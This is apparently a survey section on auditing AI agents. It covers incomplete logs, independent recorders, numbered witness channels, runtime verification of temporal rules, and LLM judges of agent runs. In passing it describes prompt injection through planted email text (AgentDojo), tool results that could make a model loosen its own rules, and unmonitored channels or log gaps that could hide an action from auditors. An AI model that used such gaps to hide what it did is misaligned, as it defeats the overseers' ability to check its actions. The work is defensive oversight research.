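| Model provider's copy | What the harness sent to the model and what the model replied | Another provider's model, or actions the harness takes without consulting a model |
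| Operating-system monitoring | Which processes ran, which files changed and how each process ended | Work done on someone else's machine |
| HANSARD's numbered channels | Whether an entry is missing from a monitored channel | Any channel without a monitor |
| Attested hardware | Which code wrote and signed the records | Traffic the operator never sends to that hardware |

For the email complaint, a gateway is probably the best single source because it records what the firm sent. Model traffic shows only what the model proposed, and the harness could have changed the recipient before running the call.

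The provider's copy is valuable because the firm cannot rewrite it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in their main GPT-5.5 test, and every one matched the proxy's log byte for byte. The provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls for the two harnesses added later, which stream their requests. An auditor would need to know in advance which calls the provider stores and for how long.

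*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that lets an auditor detect omissions from a record without a second copy. It places components called witnesses at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation. Each witness numbers the events on its channel in order. If the record contains entries 41, 42 and 44, the auditor knows that entry 43 is missing. The witness must assign the numbers because a harness that numbered its own entries could leave out an email and give the next action number 43.

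A gap in the numbering becomes visible only when the next entry arrives, so someone could drop the last entry before a shutdown without being noticed. HANSARD's witnesses continuously publish fingerprints of their logs, which limits how much can disappear this way. An action on an unmonitored channel never gets a number, so it leaves no gap. Sardianos and colleagues therefore have the firm publish a signed list of monitored and known unmonitored channels before the agent starts work. An auditor could then distinguish evidence the firm never planned to collect from evidence that has disappeared. HANSARD is an architecture, not a working system, and the paper has no measurements showing whether monitoring all five points would be affordable.

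The witnesses keep their signing keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. Attestation lets an outsider verify which code is running there. An auditor could use it to check that the firm had not replaced the recorder with one that skips certain emails, but not that every email reached the recorder, because the firm still controls the network around it.

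### What the rules require

Current rules deal more with keeping logs than with showing that they are complete. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Zhao and colleagues point out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A harness that logs its own actions could satisfy a plain reading of this requirement without giving an auditor anything to compare the log with.

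These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit assessment. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. Whether Article 12 covers an agent depends on how the agent is used, so an ordinary email assistant may fall outside it.

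Once the duties apply, firms must keep the logs for at least six months. Sardianos and colleagues consider six months short compared with how long intrusions can go unnoticed and lawsuits can take. They suggest keeping the fingerprints for years, which costs little. If the firm has deleted a log, the fingerprint cannot replace it, but it can still authenticate any copy that someone else has.

Technical standards could fill in the details, but the relevant ones are unfinished. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a working-group draft called AI Identity Management System (AIMS). According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, it began as a personal draft that reused existing identity standards for agents. The September 2026 version imposes no legal duty, but it requires tamper-evident audit records and specifies seven fields that they must include. As noted earlier, these fields omit the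 arguments that determine an action's effect. Zhao and colleagues add that no field could reveal an event that nobody recorded.

A separate IETF draft on audit architecture comes closer to addressing the problem, because it has every participant in an interaction write its own audit records. A mail service's record could then be compared with the agent's. But attestation and logging by an independent third party are optional, and a firm that wanted to hide an omission would have little reason to choose them.

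The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems in general. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes its scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard reached its final draft in spring 2026. Its exact status is less clear, because ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* page has listed it as under publication, while the project record that Zhao and colleagues cite from September still placed it at the final-draft stage. The European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, entered its enquiry stage in May 2026. Its publication is planned for 30 May 2027, which would leave firms about six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

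Zhao and colleagues want such guidance to require an independent record for every class of consequential action, and routine comparison of that record with the log. Of the rule changes discussed here, this one would do the most to expose omissions. Zhao and colleagues would limit the independent record to the fields the audit needs, because a full second copy of customers' emails would create a new privacy risk.

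### When one company runs everything

Requiring a second record doesn't settle who should write it. In the March case, the agent's team, the identity team and the IT department each control one of the three logs. Zhao and colleagues treat the last two logs as independent, which is reasonable when guarding against a faulty agent or a careless team. But all three teams report to the firm's management, so the logs are not independent if management wants to hide the email. Dai and colleagues likewise assume that their ledger's operator is honest, and rely on the model provider's copy if that assumption fails.

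The provider's copy offers no such protection when an AI company runs its own agent on its own model, because the company could then control that copy as well as the harness, the proxy, the operating system and the gateway. Sardianos and colleagues concede that a design within one organisation cannot defeat a recorder that colludes in the deception. They propose involving other organisations, so that a false record conflicts with another organisation's record.

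When an agent sends an email, makes a payment or places an order, the recipient's mail server, the bank or the supplier has its own record. An auditor could check the log against these records without installing anything at the company, but would need to know who holds them and have a right to see them. No outside party has a record by default of actions that stay inside the company, such as an agent reading customer files or changing its own permissions. A regulator or an appointed auditor could operate the recorder for these actions. Nobody has yet shown how this could work without giving the outsider access to most of the company's private data, or how the outsider would know that the company had connected every system to the recorder.

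### Actions that pass no common point

Even an accurate second recorder captures only the actions that pass through it. An agent with a mail tool, a browser and a command line can send the same email in three ways, and a mail gateway may record only one of them. One solution is to block every route that has no recorder. Dai and colleagues did this in their GPT-5.5 runs by confining each harness to a private network whose only exit was the logging proxy. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The auditor then needs to show only that there is no other way out of the network, instead of ruling out every possible unrecorded action.

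Confinement was easy for coding tasks whose only outside connection was to the model. An email agent has to reach mail servers, websites and customer databases, and every permitted destination needs its own reliable record. Some actions also happen outside the firm's network. If the agent asks a hosted tool to contact a customer, the firm's recorder captures the request, but the tool provider's machine sends the email. The auditor would then depend on the provider's log and would have to establish that it, too, is complete.

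Researchers could measure coverage by sending test actions through each of an agent's known routes, including browsers, hosted tools and other agents, and counting how many appear in the second record. None of the work discussed here reports such a measurement for a deployed agent with a realistic set of tools. The test would miss routes that the testers didn't think of, and an agent with a command line may find some.

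## Enforcement: checking rules over long runs

An auditor with a complete log still has to check it against the firm's rules. Many rules concern the order, timing or total of several actions, so a program that checks one call at a time can approve every call in a run that breaks the rules.

### Permitted steps in a forbidden sequence

Suppose a firm lets its agent pay suppliers without approval, up to $1,000 per payment and $2,000 a day. The agent settles a $4,500 invoice with five payments of $900 in one day. A check on the size of each payment allows all five. The third payment exceeds the daily limit, but a checker can detect this only if it has a record of the first two.

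*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) describes two banking runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text planted in emails or web pages can redirect an agent. In both runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The payee's account number appears in the transaction history in the legitimate run, but only in an email in the other. Both payment calls look ordinary on their own, and only the earlier steps show which one the agent should not have made.

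### What AgentSpec and Progent check

Two well-known rule systems for agents start from the single tool call. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule names a trigger, the conditions to check and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money (trigger) and the recipient is not a family member (condition), the software asks the user to confirm (response). The software can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the model reconsider its plan.

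Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules and rules written by o1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced:

| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | Flagged over 90% of risky programs | Flagged 87.26% |
| Controls a robot arm | No hazardous task completed | Stopped 95.56% of risky cases |
| Drives a car | Obeyed the law in all 8 scenarios | Obeyed it in 5 of 8 |

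In the coding tests, the agent tried to run code in 422 of 750 risky tasks, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the fault in question. Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. For the robot, they describe 95.56% as both precision and the share of risky cases stopped. But the share of risky cases stopped is recall, which they report as 70.96%, so one of these descriptions must be wrong.

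Checking the conditions took about one to three milliseconds. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%.

An AgentSpec condition can in principle examine everything the agent has done so far, so a rule could add up earlier payments. But the rule's author has to write that calculation in ordinary code, because AgentSpec has no operators for "earlier", "since" or "within 24 hours". The tests mostly concern the current action or the current state of the environment.

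*Progent* (2025) restricts an agent to the tool calls its task needs. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Progent's rules allow or forbid calls under stated conditions and can specify a fallback when a call is blocked. During a run, a model checks whether a tool's result calls for a rule change and, if so, drafts it. This lets earlier events affect later checks, but hostile text in a tool result might cause the model to relax the rules. Shah and Kathrotia describe a safeguard in which a logic solver detects updates that would widen the agent's privileges, which then need approval. Progent's guarantees still depend on the rules being correct and complete.

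### A rule as a three-state machine

Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, offers a general way to express rules about history. It checks a run against a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "once in the past" and "since". Take the opening section's rule about external email, widened to cover all external calls: once the agent has read customer data, it may make none unless a sanitising step, such as removing names, lies between. As a formula,

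$$\square\,\big(\text{external} \rightarrow \neg(\neg\text{sanitise}\ \mathsf{S}\ \text{read})\big)$$

where $\square$ means "always" and $\mathsf{S}$ means "since". Whenever the agent makes an external call, it must not be true that it has read customer data and not sanitised anything since.

A monitor for this rule needs only three states: *clear* when the agent holds no unsanitised customer data, *holding* when it does, and *violated* once it makes an external call while holding such data.

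| Current state | Agent reads customer data | Agent sanitises | Agent makes external call | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Holding | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Holding | Holding | Clear | Violated | Holding |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The machine treats one sanitising step as covering everything the agent has read so far. It also uses the log's labels without checking them. It cannot determine whether the customer is still identifiable after a step that removed names, because that depends on the meaning of what remains.

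A live monitor must also account for steps the agent has not taken yet. Three-valued temporal logic returns "true" if every possible continuation keeps the rule, "false" if every continuation breaks it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For this rule, the monitor can return "false" as soon as the agent sends unsanitised data, but it cannot return "true" while the agent can still act, because the next call might break the rule. An inconclusive verdict may resolve as the run continues, but only other evidence can resolve an undecidable verdict, which in this report results from a gap in the record of past steps.

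Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor limited to watching a program and halting it can enforce only safety properties. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite point, and no later step can repair the breach. The customer-data rule is a safety property, so a mediation layer such as Aegis could enforce it by blocking the external call. A duty such as "eventually inform the customer" is not a safety property, because the agent could always fulfill it later. A deadline makes the breach definite, but halting the agent still does not inform the customer. Such duties matter in practice, since unfulfilled duties outnumbered forbidden actions on a coding-safety benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite.

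### The same run with one step missing

Take a run in which the agent reads customer records twice and removes the names each time before contacting anyone outside. With a complete log, the monitor is always in one known state. If the log lacks an entry, the auditor can follow every state that the missing step could have led to:

| Step | Complete log | Entry 5 missing | Entry 4 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
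| 1. Read customer records | Holding | Holding | Holding |
| 2. Remove names | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| 3. Query outside service | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| 4. Read more records | Holding | Holding | Clear or holding |
| 5. Remove names | Clear | Clear, holding or violated | Clear |
| 6. Send email | Clear | Clear or violated | Clear |
| Verdict | Complied | Undecidable | Complied |

If entry 5 is missing, the agent may have removed the names, done something irrelevant or made a forbidden external call. The auditor can't reach a verdict, because at least one of these histories complies and at least one does not. If entry 4 is missing instead, the auditor can still reach a verdict. The agent was clear before step 4, so whatever it did then was permitted, and entry 5 shows that it removed the names from any data it may have read.

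This method works only if the auditor knows that an entry is missing. Otherwise, the monitor would go straight from step 4 to step 6 and report a violation, even though the agent had removed the names. A hidden gap can also make a run falsely appear compliant, for example if the log omits the only entry showing that the agent read customer data. The numbered channels that Sardianos and colleagues propose would reveal such gaps on any channel with a monitor.

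### When a missing field matters

According to the proposition of Nian and colleagues from the opening section, a rule is undecidable if a required field is missing throughout the log. Their proof takes the following condition as necessary for any verdict:

$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s_i \in S_\pi} \hat F(s_i)$$

Here $S_\pi$ is the set of steps that could bear on rule $\pi$. As before, $F_\pi$ denotes the required fields and $\hat F(s_i)$ the recoverable ones. The proof is correct if a field counts as "required" only when the auditor can reach neither verdict without it. The earlier rule that demands both a listed address and approval does not fit this definition, because an unlisted address is enough to establish a violation, with or without approval.

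A more exact definition starts from the histories that could have left a given log. Let $C(L)$ be the set of complete records that could have left log $L$. Then

$$\pi(L) = \begin{cases} \text{comply} & \text{if every record in } C(L) \text{ complies} \\ \text{violate} & \text{if every record in } C(L) \text{ violates} \\ \text{undecidable} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this definition, an auditor needs both the address and the approval to find compliance, but either can be enough to find a violation. A firm could therefore list two sets of fields for each rule, one for each verdict. The proposition still holds for fields that both verdicts need, such as the approval field in a rule that requires only approval.

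The proposition also doesn't cover a log that is missing a single step. In the run without entry 5, the log format may have every required field, and the other entries may fill them all in. The proof's condition then holds, but the rule is still undecidable. A firm that chose its log format based on the proposition would still need to look for missing entries.

Nian and colleagues summarise how many rules a record can settle with the *structural policy decidability rate*:

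$$\mathrm{SPDR} = \frac{|\{\pi_j \in \Pi : \pi_j(L) \neq \text{undecidable}\}|}{|\Pi|}$$

where $\Pi$ is the firm's set of structural rules. If a firm has four rules and its log can settle all but the one on approvals, SPDR is 3/4. The measure gives every rule equal weight, so the firm could raise the score to 9/10 by adding six trivial rules that its log can always settle. It would be harder to game if the firm fixed the list in advance and reported the most serious rules separately.

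### How length changes the odds

If a recorder captures each step independently with probability $p$, the log of an $n$-step run is complete with probability $p^n$.

| Steps in the run | Complete log, $p = 0.999$ | Complete log, $p = 0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% |

The expected action coverage rate in the first column is 99.9% at every run length. But to have a 95% chance of logging every step of a 1,000-step run, the recorder could miss only about one step in 19,500.

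An incomplete log can still show whether the agent broke a rule, depending on the question. If the log shows that the agent read customer data 20 steps before it sent the email, only those 20 steps matter to whether that email broke the rule. If each step is logged with probability $p = 0.999$, the log has all 20 about 98% of the time. But if the firm claims that the agent never broke the rule during the run, a gap almost anywhere in the log could hide a violation.

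It is also unrealistic to assume that log entries are lost independently. A recorder that fails for an hour loses many consecutive entries from a few runs and none from the rest. For the same average loss, more runs have complete logs than if losses were independent, but the affected runs are much harder to audit.

### Replaying recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues tested temporal rules on existing logs without running any agents. The rules can include time limits and variables such as the payee, and an existing program, MonPoly, checks them. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: destroying something, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. They also wrote narrower rules for two AgentDojo environments.

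| Rule and data | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five general rules, AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Payment needs approval, banking | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payee must appear in account data, banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Sending data needs approval, workspace | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Recipient must appear in directory, workspace | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The general rules also flagged 71.8% of the 483 attack chains in STAC, a collection in which mostly harmless calls lead to a harmful final step. STAC has no harmless runs for comparison.

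These detection rates provide little evidence about whether temporal logic helps. An AgentDojo run has one user message at the start, and the user can't approve anything later. Every risky action therefore breaks the general rules, and a list of risky keywords would give the same result. A rule that flags 29.3% of harmless runs could help people choose which runs to review, but it would block too much work to be used as an automatic gate.

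The two narrower rules do depend on history. The payee rule roughly halves the false alarms in banking but loses about nine percentage points of detection. The banking sample has only 25 harmless runs, so Kekatos and colleagues also pooled 700 harmless runs from many models. In the pooled runs, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not have added any, because it flags a subset of the payments that the general rule flags, so the small loss of detection is the more informative result.

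History-based rules also need a trustworthy record, because an attacker who can plant text in the record may be able to make an unknown recipient look familiar.

Approvals need not be hard to record. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents must ask for confirmation before they change anything. Kekatos and colleagues found the user's permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so nobody can use it to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

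One proposal is that every log entry have twelve fields: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and trust domain. None of these fields is a sequence number. An auditor could detect some missing steps by comparing the state after one entry with the state before the next, but would miss an unrecorded email or database query that left the logged state unchanged.

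### Summarised context and changed instructions

An agent may lose its instructions during a long run, because the harness replaces older turns with a summary when the conversation grows too long for the model's context. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summarisers kept an average of 17% of users' constraints. An agent told at the start not to email anyone outside the firm might no longer have that instruction 500 steps later. A monitor outside the model can still enforce the rule if someone has entered it there. If the agent then breaks the rule, the auditor also needs to know what the summary omitted, because the harness rather than the model may be at fault.

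Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose recording every transfer of state in the harness. Besides tool calls, these include:

- what the agent observes and what the harness loads into its context
- summaries of older turns
- additions to long-term memory, and mergers of existing entries
- rollbacks to an earlier state
- tasks passed to other agents

Each record links the transfer's inputs to its outputs by identifiers and hashes. It also lists the authority for the transfer, the constraints in force and the result of any check.

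The test used 240 controlled runs. Half were harmless, and half had a planted fault from one of six types, such as a constraint lost in a summary or an approval reused after a rollback.

| Record | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of run events | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, mechanical checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
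| Transfer records, with model checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The comparison favours transfer records because Shah and Kathrotia designed them to expose this kind of fault. A log of tool calls detected 20 of the 120 faults, the size of one family. The result shows that an auditor needs more than tool calls to find these faults, but it does not show how often they occur in real deployments.

The tests that removed fields are more informative. Removing the links between inputs and outputs cut the share of faulty steps identified from 98.3% to 48.3%, and removing the identifiers for approvals and cached state cut it to 65.0%. The full records averaged 524 bytes, and writing a record and running its mechanical checks took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the transfer.

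Users also change their instructions during a run. Shah and Kathrotia describe work on tracking which permissions depend on which part of a request. If a user first asks the agent to email two customers and later drops one, the harness can revoke only the permission to email that customer. For an audit, the harness would have to log both versions of the request and the time of the change, since an email may have been permitted when the agent drafted it but forbidden when the agent sent it.

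### Approvals that go stale

An approval can expire even if nobody withdraws it. Kekatos and colleagues express the rule that consent lasts 24 hours by describing its violation:

$$\text{export}(o) \land \neg\,\text{ONCE}_{[0,24]}\,\text{consent}(o)$$

This reads "the agent exports object $o$, and nobody has consented to that within the past 24 hours". In Kekatos and colleagues' test, a user consents at hour 0. The monitor accepts an export at hour 12 and flags one at hour 48. The user consents again at hour 50, and the monitor accepts an export at hour 60. The three exports are identical apart from their times, so the monitor needs timestamps to tell which one breaks the rule. None of the attack benchmarks had timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote the log for this test themselves. The test therefore shows that the logic can express such a rule, but it doesn't measure how often agents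 break it.

An approval may also cover more actions than the user intended. If the mail service sends an email but its reply gets lost, the harness may retry and send a second copy under the same approval. Shah and Kathrotia report that agents can reuse one approval when they retry, change plans, delegate or resume after a crash, even if every attempt gets a new single-use token. The remedy is to count each approval's uses and store the count with the issuer, because a rollback could erase a count kept in the conversation.

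An approval can be recent and unused but be based on facts that have since changed. The open-source tool *auditable* records what each decision relied on, using a graph model called GRADE. One layer of the graph shows the order of the steps, and the other shows which earlier results each step used. The second layer labels each link as observed, declared or inferred, so an auditor can see how strong the evidence for it is.

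In the tool's main example, an agent approves a payment of $2,083.20 that the budget covers. Six days later, the budget has fallen below that amount. The tool repeats the decision with the current budget, finds that the payment no longer qualifies and reverses it. The ledger that comes with the tool is for demonstrations and tests, so a firm would have to connect a system that can reverse real payments.

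The payment in the example was within budget when the agent approved it, so the example doesn't show that the agent broke a rule. Later spending may have reduced the budget. An auditor should therefore check the decision twice, using the facts available at the time to test compliance and current facts to decide whether to reverse the payment. The first check is possible only if the harness saved the original facts, because a pointer to a live budget would return only today's figure.

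Some systems restore an earlier state instead of reversing a single action. According to Shah and Kathrotia, AgentRewind saves matching checkpoints of the agent's context and a controlled environment, and resumes with information from the failed attempts. Restoring both may not be enough. In other work they cite, the server running the model kept cached computations from an abandoned branch, and these changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. None of these methods can recall an email that has left the firm, so another approach holds external actions in a buffer until a check has passed.

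### The delay before anyone notices

A correct verdict is less useful if it comes months after the violation. Nian and colleagues define *audit detection latency* for a violated rule as

$$\mathrm{ADL} = t_{\text{detect}} - t_{\text{violate}}$$

Here $t_{\text{violate}}$ is the time of the first action that breaks the rule, and $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the earliest time an auditor could establish the violation from the record. Suppose the agent sends an unapproved email at 10:00, and the approval server uploads its log at midnight. An auditor cannot see that no approval existed until the log is uploaded, so ADL is 14 hours.

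ADL measures when the evidence is ready, not when someone looks at it. A firm that discovers in August what its log already showed in June has an ADL of zero. Separately measuring the time between the evidence being ready and someone noticing the violation would show whether the firm needs better records or more frequent checks. ADL is also undefined for violations that nobody detects, so a firm's average could improve just because it stopped finding the difficult ones.

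A live monitor can sometimes warn of harm before it happens. In the AgentDojo replay, the general rules of Kekatos and colleagues raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. The median early warning came one tool call ahead. That might be enough for software to pause the agent, but a person would have time to respond only if the agent waited. Some early alarms may have been coincidental, since these rules flag every risky action, whether or not it is part of the attack.

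### Memory, missing rules and runs that last for days

The three-state machine needs the same small amount of memory for ten steps as for ten million. Other rules need more as the run grows. To apply the payee rule, a monitor has to store every payee in the account data. A 24-hour limit lets it discard older consents, but it must keep any approval that never expires. If the monitor discards old payees to save space, it will flag legitimate payments. It will miss violations if it instead stores payees in a compressed form that sometimes matches a new payee to a known one. Gaps in the log make it harder to limit memory, because the monitor must keep track of several possible histories. None of the work discussed here establishes how much a monitor can discard before its verdicts become unreliable, or how it could detect that point and return "undecidable".

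Firms also have no good way to tell whether their set of rules is complete. Of the STAC attacks, 136 ended in an action outside the five general classes, such as a change to a spam filter or a calendar. Some rules that o1 wrote for AgentSpec protected only the sensitive files named in its examples and missed similar ones. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which 84% to 96% of the security rules in developers' instruction files for agents had no matching control in the harness. SPDR cannot reveal such omissions, because it counts only the rules the firm wrote down.

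Existing tests are also much shorter than the runs that cause these problems. The coding runs in the AgentSpec tests averaged 25.4 seconds. Kekatos and colleagues replayed short recorded tasks and ran their timed rules only on logs they had written themselves. Shah and Kathrotia say their approach still needs testing on production systems.

Zhao and colleagues describe a test with planted violations and deleted records. Researchers could extend it to runs of several days in which users change their instructions, approvals expire and services fail. They would delete log entries one at a time and in bursts, and tell the auditor about only some of the gaps. For each run length, they could report how many verdicts were correct, wrong or undecidable. The wrong verdicts matter most, because an auditor who receives "undecidable" at least knows to look for more evidence.

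## Enforcement: checking rules about meaning

The three-state monitor relies on the log's labels, so it cannot settle the complaint about the email, which concerns what the text revealed. Nian and colleagues' fourth open problem is to determine which semantic rules, such as "disclose nothing that could identify the customer", a program can check from the record, and how many extra fields the record would need.

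### Why no list of fields settles the rule

Zhao and colleagues list "discloses no identifying information" among the claims that cannot be decided even with every required record. Suppose an agent emails a supplier that "a client in Leeds needs a later delivery because she is recovering from a hip operation". The email contains no name, address or account number, but a supplier with only one client in Leeds would know at once who she is. A supplier with hundreds of clients there would learn little from it. The harness logs the same text, recipient and time in both cases, so the record cannot show whether the agent broke the rule.

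Logging more about the email doesn't help, because the missing fact is what the recipient already knows. The firm could detect an identification built up over several emails by keeping everything it has sent to that supplier, but it cannot log what the supplier has heard from other people. A checkable version of the rule must therefore either make an assumption about what the recipient knows or ignore it.

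### Replacing the rule with a stricter one

Let $V$ be the set of histories that break the original rule and $S$ the set that break its structural replacement. If $V \subseteq S$, the replacement catches every violation but may also forbid harmless emails. If $S \subseteq V$, it raises no false alarms but may miss violations. The replacement is faithful only if $S = V$.

The firm could ban free text in external emails and allow only templates such as "Your order will arrive on [date]". The log would need to record the template's identifier and the value and source of each inserted field. An auditor could then check every email mechanically, but the agent could no longer write an ordinary reply. The rule could still miss violations if a template included an order number and the recipient was the courier who had delivered that order. Someone would still have to judge what each template reveals,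 but only once, before deployment.

A looser replacement bans names, addresses and account numbers copied from the customer's record. Enforcing it requires a log that contains the values the agent read, or some protected form of them. The rule would permit the email about the hip operation but block a harmless email that addresses the customer by name.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) recommends splitting a policy into clauses, turning each clause into a test on individual log events where possible, and separately marking the clauses that remain open to interpretation. Its main open problem is how to build and validate these tests.

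### Labels that follow the data

Nian and colleagues list data-flow markers among the fields that logs often lack. With these markers, the firm labels each value in a customer's record, for example as health data, and everything derived from that value inherits the label. The log must include the labels, the links between each step's inputs and outputs, and the kinds of data each recipient may receive. A rule that suppliers may not receive health data would then catch the email about the operation, however the agent worded it.

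It is hard to trace a language model's output to its sources. When ordinary code copies a field, the source is clear, but a model writes an email from everything in its context. The cautious solution is to give the email every label in that context. An email that says only "thank you" would then count as health data if the agent had read the customer's record earlier. Any narrower labelling depends on an estimate of which inputs influenced the text. The firm could have a separate agent draft the email from only the fields it needs, though this would add another hand-off to log.

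Labels also don't cover facts that arrive without one, such as a diagnosis that an employee types into the chat, or facts that the agent infers. For example, if suppliers may receive order data, the agent could deduce an illness from a customer's orders and mention it to a supplier in an email labelled only as order data.

Checking the text instead of the labels can also miss violations. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on cases whose visible content did not reveal the policy. People reviewed 600 runs without the policy in the prompt and 600 with it. The violations persisted across the models tested, though the paper does not claim to estimate how often they occur in deployment.

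### Rules that compare several runs

An auditor cannot check some confidentiality rules from one log because they concern how the agent would have behaved with different data. Suppose one agent serves many customers, and the firm promises that no customer's private data affects what another customer sees. The log shows the agent telling customer A, "Your delivery address is 12 Mill Lane." If that address belongs to customer B, the agent has leaked it, but the sentence doesn't show whose address it is.

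An ordinary rule permits or forbids each run on its own. In 2010, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider described hyperproperties, which are requirements on sets of runs. Xu applies the idea to model judges in *The Oversight Gap* (2026). To test the firm's promise that B's data won't affect A's answers, an auditor would repeat A's request with only B's data changed. If A's answer changes and the system is otherwise deterministic, B's data must have affected it. The auditor needs the logs of both runs because the evidence is the difference between them.

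Let $P_0$ be the distribution of logs from clean runs and $P_1$ the distribution from leaking runs. For any judge $M$ that sees one log,

$$\mathrm{BA}(M) \leq \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean runs approved. TV is the total variation distance, which is 1 if the distributions never overlap and 0 if they are identical, in which case even a perfect judge does no better than chance.

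Xu built such a case from 40 kinds of personal data by drawing the customer's own value and the other customer's value at random from the same pool:

| Information given to the judge | Balanced accuracy without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One log | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| A second run with other data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

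With a real second run and the rule, accuracy was still 86.3% in sessions of 16 turns. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced. A newer model might use a second run better, but it could not beat the bound for a single log. When Xu let the judges answer "cannot verify", they gave that answer in only 12.6% of these undecidable cases.

The bottom row suggests that one log could be enough to detect some leaks. If the firm had logged A's correct address at the time of the reply, an auditor could see from that log that the agent gave the wrong one. This works only where the auditor knows which value to compare. In another test, Xu had judges compare just the requested field across two runs. They caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged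 75.7% of clean runs, because the wording also changes for harmless reasons.

To repeat a run, the harness must also save the original state, tool results and software versions, and keep the repeated run from sending real emails. Because responses vary randomly, the auditor needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs under each condition to detect a difference of size $\varepsilon$ between two response distributions.

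The rule about identifying the customer has a similar structure. An email protects her identity if, given what the recipient knows, it could equally have been about several other customers. To check this, the auditor has to compare the actual run with runs about those other customers, but the log does not contain those runs.

### How well models judge agent logs

The firm could instead ask a language model to judge whether each email breaks the rule. For an auditor to review the verdict, the log must contain the email's full text, the version of the rule, all the input the judge received, and the judge's model and prompt. Each check requires a model call and exposes customer data to another system. The judge also relies on the log being accurate, and models often overlook careful alterations to it.

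Judges can do well on single responses. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 86.7% of labels, while people agreed with each other on 88.9%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people.

Results on agent logs vary much more. *PROBE* (2026) compared a judge with people on four semantic policies. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) used a committee of three models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) on runs from ClawsBench. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted faults in simulated support-desk runs, so the correct labels were known. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the automated quality gate of a deployed food-ordering agent.

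| Work | Sample | Agreement between people | Violations or faults missed | Clean cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PROBE* | 207 cases | All but one case | 4 of 42 | 121 of 165 |
| *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* | 30 runs | 27 of 30 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 25 |
| Mohammadi, judge told to check each step | Four types of hidden fault | Not needed | None | 0 of 100 |
| *Catching One in Five* | 100 conversations | Not reported | 23 of 23 | Not reported |

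The PROBE judge flagged 77% of cases, while people found violations in 20%. The committee missed most violations, but there were only five, too few for a reliable rate. A firm therefore can't assume that a judge will raise false alarms rather than miss violations.

Mohammadi's perfect result came from a narrow simulation and depended on telling the judge to check each step. When the same model was given only the request and final reply, it could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often because its input was identical.

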